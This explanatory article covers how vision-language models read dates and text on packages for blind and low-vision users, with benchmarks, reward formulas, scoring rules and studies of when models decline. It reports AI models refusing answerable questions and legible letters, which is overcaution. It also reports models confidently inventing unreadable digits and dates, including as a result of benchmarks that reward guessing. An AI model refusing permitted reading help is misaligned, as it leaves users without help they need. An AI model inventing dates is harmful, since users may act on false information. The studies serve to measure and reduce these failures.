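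The test has 400 questions about identity cards, receipts, invoices and prescriptions. One hundred come from OCRBench, an existing test of text reading. Others use photographs from WildReceipt, a collection of receipts, or 200 card and document templates that GPT-4o generated and the researchers filled with fictional details. Software located the characters of each answer in the image and blurred or covered some at random. Several models, including Qwen2.5-VL-72B, judged whether each damaged character was still visible, so the legibility labels depend partly on what models could read. The researchers also mention checking the results by hand.

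Each response gets separate scores for the clear characters, the unclear characters and the final answer. All three use the edit distance from the character error rate:

similarity = 1 − edit distance / length of the longer text

Suppose the 4 in "14 MAR" is illegible. The correct answer is a 1, a gap and "MAR". A model that writes "14 MAR" gets one of six characters wrong but still scores 0.83 for its final answer, even though it invented the illegible digit. Scoring the unclear characters separately makes that error count for more. If nothing is legible, an empty answer scores 1 and any date scores 0.

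Training took place in two stages, starting from Qwen2.5-VL-7B. In the first, the model learned from examples of damaged words with written reasoning about which characters were legible. GPT-4o supplied descriptions of the images, and the text-only model DeepSeek-R1 turned them into reasoning. The second stage used reinforcement learning, in which the model writes several answers to each question and a formula rewards them:

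reward = c₁ × unclear characters + c₂ × clear characters + c₃ × final answer

The weights c₁ to c₃ set how much each score counts. The training procedure subtracts the group's average reward from each answer's reward and divides by the standard deviation. It then makes answers with positive results more likely and those with negative results less likely. A model that leaves a gap in one answer can thus learn from its other attempts that filled it.

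| Model | Clear characters | Unclear characters | Final answer | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 22.8 | 36.1 | 31.7 | 30.2 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 19.8 | 33.7 | 26.2 | 26.6 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 36.9 | 34.6 | 33.5 | 35.0 |
| InternVL3-38B | 13.1 | 19.8 | 13.0 | 15.3 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-32B | 16.6 | 32.8 | 17.0 | 22.1 |
| Trained model, first stage only | 49.7 | 57.3 | 49.7 | 52.2 |
| Trained model, both stages | 55.5 | 61.3 | 57.4 | 58.1 |

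He and colleagues highlight their model's lead of about 28 points over GPT-4o. Its lead over Gemini 2.5 Pro, the best of the other models, is 23 points, but ranges from 8 on the OCRBench questions to 13 on the cards and 31 on the receipts. The receipts come from WildReceipt, which also supplied training data, and they make up roughly 60 percent of the overall average. That average therefore probably overstates how well the training would carry over to other documents.

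The scores for clear characters are suspiciously low. GPT-4o did worse on clear characters than on unclear ones, yet it matched the trained model on ordinary questions about text in everyday scenes, where both scored 180 points. Some of its low score may be due to an unfamiliar answer format, which the trained model had seen in training. The gain over the original model is also uncertain, because the paper gives identical results for the small Qwen model and one about ten times its size, probably by mistake.

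The comparison of rewards is more convincing because it compares versions of the same model. The model scored 44.2 on unclear characters when the reward covered only clear characters, 54.1 when it covered only the final answer, and 61.3 when it included all three parts. Rewarding a model only for reading well therefore doesn't teach it to stop when characters are unclear. The training did little harm to normal reading, since the trained model scored within two points of the original on each of three standard sets of questions.

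The method suits the carton with a smudged digit well. But He et al. damaged text that was in the frame, so their results don't show what the model would do with a photograph of the wrong side of the carton. Teaching a model to decline questions about text outside the frame requires other training examples.

### Dates in barcodes

Some packages give the date somewhere other than in the printed text, but an ordinary retail barcode contains only a product number, which an app looks up in a database. The barcode is still useful for identifying the product, and scanning it is much less likely to produce an invented answer than using a language model. Its last digit is a check digit calculated from the others, so if the scanner misreads any single digit, the check fails and the scanner returns nothing.

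Newer two-dimensional codes, which look like small grids of squares, can hold more. GS1, the organisation behind retail barcode numbers, defines a numbered field for each kind of information. The code on the milk carton could contain these:

| Field | Meaning | Content |
|---|---|---|
| 01 | Product number | 05012345678900 |
| 10 | Lot number | L040326 |
| 15 | Best-before date | 260314 |

A use-by date would go in field 17, which is for expiry dates. The date always runs year, month, day, so 260314 can only mean 14 March 2026. An app that reads this code can't confuse the lot number with the date, the day with the month, or "best before" with "use by", as long as the manufacturer filled in the fields correctly.

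The date fields are optional, though, and many square codes on packages only open a marketing page. Because the date changes, a manufacturer has to print a new code for each batch and can't include one in the package design. GS1 wants shop tills to read two-dimensional codes by the end of 2027, which may encourage more manufacturers to add dates. A blind user still has to get the code in front of the camera, and as Tran and colleagues point out, barcodes can be missing or damaged.

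If the code contains no date, the app should look again for a printed one. It shouldn't give a language model the product number and ask when such milk usually expires, because the model would again be guessing from its prior. If the code does contain a date, the app can name its source: "Best before 14 March 2026, according to the code on the carton."

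## Declining to answer and asking for a better photograph

If neither a code nor the print on a package gives a readable date, an app can still guess. Whether it should depends on how likely the guess is to be right and how much a wrong date costs. Suppose a test gives 1 point for a right answer and 0 for declining, and takes away c points for a wrong answer. A model with probability p of being right then earns, on average,

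p − (1 − p) × c

by answering. This beats the 0 points for declining only if

p > c / (1 + c)

The threshold is 0 if errors carry no penalty, 0.5 if c is 1, and 0.9 if c is 9. In the example of the tin with the smudged year, the model gave 2028 a probability of two-thirds, so it should answer only if the penalty for a wrong year is less than 2 points. If a carton's date is out of frame and could be any of ten dates, the model should guess only if the penalty is less than a ninth of a point.

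The same scoring changes the result of the earlier test on 200 packages, in which Model A always gave a date and Model B sometimes declined.

| Cost of a wrong date | Model A | Model B | A model that always declines |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 108 | 96 | 0 |
| 1 | 16 | 76 | 0 |
| 9 | −720 | −84 | 0 |

Model A scores higher only if the penalty for a wrong date is less than a sixth of a point. With a penalty of 9 points, which might be more appropriate for medicine than for milk, both models score lower than an app that never answers.

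### Why tests reward guessing

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, apply this reasoning to the tests companies use to compare models. A test that counts only right answers sets c to 0, so any guess with some chance of being right beats "I don't know". Nine of the ten popular tests they examined gave no credit for that reply, and one gave partial credit. They argue that optimising models for such tests produces models that guess.

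"Why Language Models Hallucinate" describes a test in which DeepSeek-V3 was asked three times for the first author's birthday and told to answer only if it knew. It gave three different wrong dates. A birthday is like the best-before date on a carton, because neither can be worked out from other details of the person or the carton.

Kalai and colleagues propose stating a confidence threshold t in each question, along with a penalty of t/(1 − t) for errors. This is the same rule solved for c, so a threshold of 0.75 means a penalty of 3 (the paper prints 2). They want mainstream tests to score this way, because a separate hallucination test would have little influence while the best-known rankings still rewarded guessing.

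Scoring may be only part of the cause. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) adds that human raters often prefer confident answers, and that models trained on their ratings learn to sound confident. Changing the scoring of every test would not remove that pressure. *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* (2026) points out that models also give wrong answers by repeating common misconceptions, not only by guessing. Similarly, a model that confidently misreads a 3 as an 8 would answer under almost any penalty for wrong answers.

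Kalai and colleagues also report no experiment in which different scoring made a model invent less. They acknowledge that sorting replies into right, wrong and "I don't know" ignores how serious an error is. A date wrong by one day would be penalized as much as one wrong by a year.

### Risk and coverage

To apply the rule, an app needs an estimate of p, which any of the detectors described earlier can provide. *Reliable Visual Question Answering* (Whitehead, Petryk and colleagues, 2022) treats the problem as selective prediction: one function proposes an answer and another decides whether to give it. The paper measures coverage and risk (the error rate among the answers given).

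Suppose an app reads ten dates with confidence 0.95, 0.9, 0.85, 0.8, 0.7, 0.6, 0.5, 0.4, 0.3 and 0.2. The dates at 0.8, 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 are wrong.

| Lowest confidence accepted | Coverage | Risk |
|---|---|---|
| 0.85 | 30% | 0% |
| 0.8 | 40% | 25% |
| 0.6 | 60% | 17% |
| 0.4 | 80% | 25% |
| 0.2 | 100% | 40% |

Plotting these pairs gives a risk-coverage curve. Risk generally rises with coverage, but a single confident error can make it high even at low coverage. Because this app gave a wrong date with a confidence of 0.8, it can't answer more than three questions in ten without a mistake.

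Whitehead and colleagues found the same problem on a large scale when they tested four models on VQA v2, a collection of questions about ordinary photographs. The best model, CLIP-ViL, was 70 percent accurate. The table shows how many questions it could answer at different levels of risk.

| Risk allowed | Using the model's own probabilities | Using a trained selector | If it declined only when wrong |
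|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 6.8% | 15.7% | 65.7% |
| 5% | 34.1% | 37.9% | 71.9% |
| 10% | 54.0% | 55.8% | 77.8% |
| 20% | 82.3% | 82.7% | 87.5% |

The selector is a probe on the model's internal representations of the image, the question and the answer. A version that used only the image could not answer any questions at 1 percent risk. An app therefore can't rely on a general check of photo quality, because a photo of a carton may show the brand clearly enough but not the date.

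A more accurate model doesn't always answer more questions at the same risk, meaning the error rate on the questions it answers. CLIP-ViL was 2.5 percentage points more accurate than ViLBERT, but when each model used its own probabilities to decide which questions to answer, ViLBERT could answer slightly more at 1 percent risk.

Whitehead and colleagues compare models using a single score called effective reliability, which is the scoring rule above with partial credit for partly right answers, averaged over all questions. When CLIP-ViL answered everything, it scored 48 percent with a penalty of 1 for a wrong answer, −153 percent with a penalty of 10 and −2,163 percent with a penalty of 100. With the selector it scored 55, 26 and 8 percent, but the share of questions it answered fell from 79 percent at the lowest penalty to 11 percent at the highest. The same trade-off applies to newer models.

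The rule fails if the model's confidence is badly calibrated. Suppose a wrong date loses 3 points, so the threshold is 0.75. A model whose confidence is 90 percent but who is right only 60 percent of the time will answer and lose an average of 0.6 points per question. If its confidence is 60 percent but it would be right 90 percent of the time, it will decline and miss an average gain of 0.6 points.

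A developer can correct for this by adjusting the threshold until the risk of error is acceptable on a set of labelled photographs, as long as the model is still more confident in right answers than in wrong ones. Whitehead and colleagues found that thresholds set this way came close to the intended risk on other questions from the same collection. But no threshold can separate invented dates from correct readings if the model is equally confident in both.

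### Getting models to decline

Huh and colleagues tested six models in 2024 on 600 VizWiz questions. Most crowd workers had considered 230 of the questions unanswerable. A response counted as declining if at least one sentence said that the model couldn't answer. The models answered once without special instructions and once with an instruction to decline unanswerable questions.

| Model | Recall, default | Recall, instructed | Precision, default | Precision, instructed |
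|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4V | 0.82 | 0.88 | 0.66 | 0.60 |
| Qwen-VL-Chat | 0.42 | 0.84 | 0.70 | 0.64 |
| BLIP-2 | 0.16 | 0.73 | 0.54 | 0.59 |
| Gemini | 0.14 | 0.51 | 0.78 | 0.65 |
| LLaVA | 0.14 | 0.74 | 0.80 | 0.70 |
| InstructBLIP | 0.10 | 0.72 | 0.63 | 0.53 |

The instruction helped most of the models a great deal, but GPT-4V already declined too often. Its scores imply that it needlessly declined about 97 of the 370 answerable questions by default and about 135 with the instruction. In exchange, it correctly declined only about 14 more unanswerable ones. (Another table in the paper implies a default recall of 0.59 for GPT-4V, so its figures are less certain than the others.)

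The labels are also debatable. People experienced in describing images answered 99 of the 230 questions labeled unanswerable, often ones that a few crowd workers had also answered but most had not.

Newer open models still rarely decline by default. In October 2026, Zhang and colleagues tested nine of them on 512 VizWiz questions, including 166 that were unanswerable. The table shows results for five of these models before and after the researchers added an instruction to decline and a modified form of contrastive decoding. The answer score measures agreement with the crowd workers' answers across all 512 questions, and a refusal scores 0.

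| Model | Unanswerable questions declined | Answer score | Effective reliability at a cost of 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 16% → 78% | 37.5 → 27.6 | −6.6 → 5.0 |
| MiniCPM-V-2.6 | 11% → 76% | 29.2 → 26.4 | −28.6 → 2.5 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 23% → 80% | 26.3 → 11.9 | −31.4 → −24.2 |
| InternVL3.5-8B | 11% → 57% | 24.4 → 17.1 | −38.1 → −34.0 |
| LLaVA-Mistral | 25% → 90% | 19.4 → 10.7 | −45.7 → −9.0 |

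Every model gave fewer correct answers. MiniCPM's answer score fell by about a tenth, Qwen3-VL's by about a quarter and Qwen2.5-VL's by more than half. Even after the change, three of the five had an effective reliability below zero, so a model that declined every question would have scored higher.

Zhang and colleagues modified contrastive decoding because the usual version removes justified refusals. A model that receives a distorted image is often more inclined to decline, so subtracting its scores for that image makes declining less likely. Without an instruction to decline, visual contrastive decoding produced only three refusals in 21,816 responses about food photographs. The modified version uses

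score with photograph and instruction + α × (score with photograph − score with reference)

where the two scores in brackets come from prompts without the instruction. The reference is either a distorted image or, as in the table, no image at all. The instruction then has its full effect, however strong the contrast is. Its wording still matters a lot. In tests on the food photographs without any contrast, changing only the wording shifted the combined share of right answers and justified refusals by up to 9.3 percentage points.

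A simple instruction may not be enough for questions about text in images. When Yao and colleagues told Qwen2.5-VL-7B to answer "I don't know" if it was uncertain, its effective reliability on the varied reading tasks of OCRBench v2 was −0.164, again worse than always declining. Training the model to mark its answers as sure or unsure worked better than this instruction in the earlier comparison of detectors.

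Models may detect that evidence is missing without reporting it. *TRAPSBench* (2026) tested this with simulated videos of moving objects. Signals inside the models distinguished cases with missing evidence with an AUROC of up to 0.91, yet the models rarely declined to answer without prompting. They also detected an impossibility in the text about four times as readily as a gap in what the video showed. This is a bad sign for questions about dates, because "What is the best-before date?" is a normal question and only the photograph can show that it has no answer. Step-by-step reasoning is not a reliable remedy, since it sometimes made the inventions worse.

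### Refusals for the wrong reason

A high refusal rate doesn't show that an app declines to answer when a photograph is unreadable. In the diary study by Gonzalez Penuela and colleagues, the app declined 59 answerable questions, yet it answered when text was unreadable. Of the declined questions, 28 were about text, which the app mostly treated as sensitive.

It wasn't consistent about sensitive content either. It refused to read the details on one participant's letter but transcribed another's in full, including information about salary payments. A third participant got around a refusal to describe a person by accidentally misspelling the request as "Discord a man there".

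These refusals can push people to seek the human help they wanted to avoid. In the survey by Garg and colleagues, 48 of 86 blind and low-vision respondents said they would mostly or always use AI alone when personal privacy mattered most. If the app won't read a medical letter, they may have to show it to someone they know. The answer-or-decline rule depends only on how likely a wrong answer is and how bad it would be, so it gives no reason to refuse a legible letter.

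### Partial answers and hedged guesses

An app that can't read a whole date can do better than giving no answer. For example, a photograph of a milk carton might show a sharp "14" followed by a smear where the month should be.

| Reply | What the user gains | What can go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| "I can't read the date." | They know not to rely on this photograph | They never hear the 14 or learn what to change |
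| "It's probably 14 March." | They have a date to act on | They may forget the "probably" |
| "The day is 14, but I can't read the month." | They hear everything that is legible | The day alone may not be enough |
| "The month is blurred. Hold the phone still and try again." | They may get the full date | The next photograph may be no better |

Applying the rule to each part of the date separately gives the partial answer. If the model's confidence is 99 percent for the day but only 60 percent for the month, then with a penalty of 9 for a wrong answer, it should give the day and leave out the month. Kalai and colleagues similarly want a model to give the most useful answer that meets the confidence threshold, such as "Sometime in autumn" instead of an exact birthday.

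For fresh milk, the day may be all the user needs. Someone who bought the carton on 5 March can work out that "14" means 14 March. The model might have guessed the same month, but the user knows when they bought the milk, and knows that they inferred the month themselves. On a tin that keeps for years, "14" is almost useless without the month and year.

Some users do want guesses. One participant in the diary study wanted the app to say "I can't be too sure" and then give its most probable answer. Another asked for "best-effort estimates with caveats" after the app failed to determine people's emotions, gender or eye colour. Huh and colleagues found that expressions of uncertainty reduced blind raters' trust, but lower trust is appropriate if the answer really is uncertain. The raters also found frequent comments about blurry photographs repetitive, except when the comments explained why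 the model couldn't answer.

A caveat is useful only if it distinguishes weak answers from strong ones. If an app adds "probably" to every date, users learn nothing from the word. The caveat should also make clear what the guess is based on. "The month looks like MAR, but it's blurred" describes weak evidence in the photograph, whereas "It's probably March" could come entirely from the language prior. If the date is out of frame, the app should say that no date is visible instead of offering a hedged guess.

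### Instructions for the next photograph

Asking for another photograph makes sense if it is likely enough to work. Suppose a new picture gives a correct reading with probability s, the app declines if it doesn't, and the extra effort costs the user k points. The average value of trying again is then

s − k

For the tin with the smudged year, if the penalty for a wrong answer is 9 points, answering immediately is worth −2.3 points on average and declining is worth 0. If a second photograph works half the time and the effort of taking it subtracts 0.1 points, trying again is worth 0.4 points. If the user doesn't know what to change and the second photograph works only one time in ten, trying again is worth no more than declining.

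In the survey by Garg and colleagues, two-thirds of those who answered a question about the hardest part of getting a product description said it was taking a good photograph. Most respondents needed two or three attempts, and only six of the 86 were very or extremely confident that they knew why a photograph had failed.

Opinions of the apps' guidance were mixed. Of 47 people who commented on Be My AI's feedback, 26 were positive, but others found it vague. One complained that it was "tough to figure out sometimes if it's a lighting, placement, or angle issue". Another pointed out that many users have been blind since birth and have no experience of photography. Several wanted guidance while they aimed the camera rather than after taking the picture.

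Seeing AI gives live feedback, beeping to help users bring an object or barcode into view. Only 14 people commented positively on this feature, while 27 made negative or mixed comments. Some objected that it made them fit the whole object into the frame when they needed only a small part. This is a particular problem for dates, because moving the phone back to include the whole carton makes the print smaller in the photo.

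Useful instructions tell the user what to move and what to keep still. Participants in the diary study suggested that an app could report that a receipt was upside down and tell them to turn it without moving the phone. For the carton, an app could say, "I can see the front, but no date. It's often on the top fold, so tilt the top towards the camera."

Suggesting where to look for the date is a good use of the model's general knowledge about packages. The same knowledge can lead a model to invent a plausible date, but if it suggests the wrong place to look, the user only has to take another photograph and isn't given a false date. If the user has photographed every side and the app still finds nothing, it should say so and offer to call a sighted person, since the date may be too faint for the software to read or may never have been printed.
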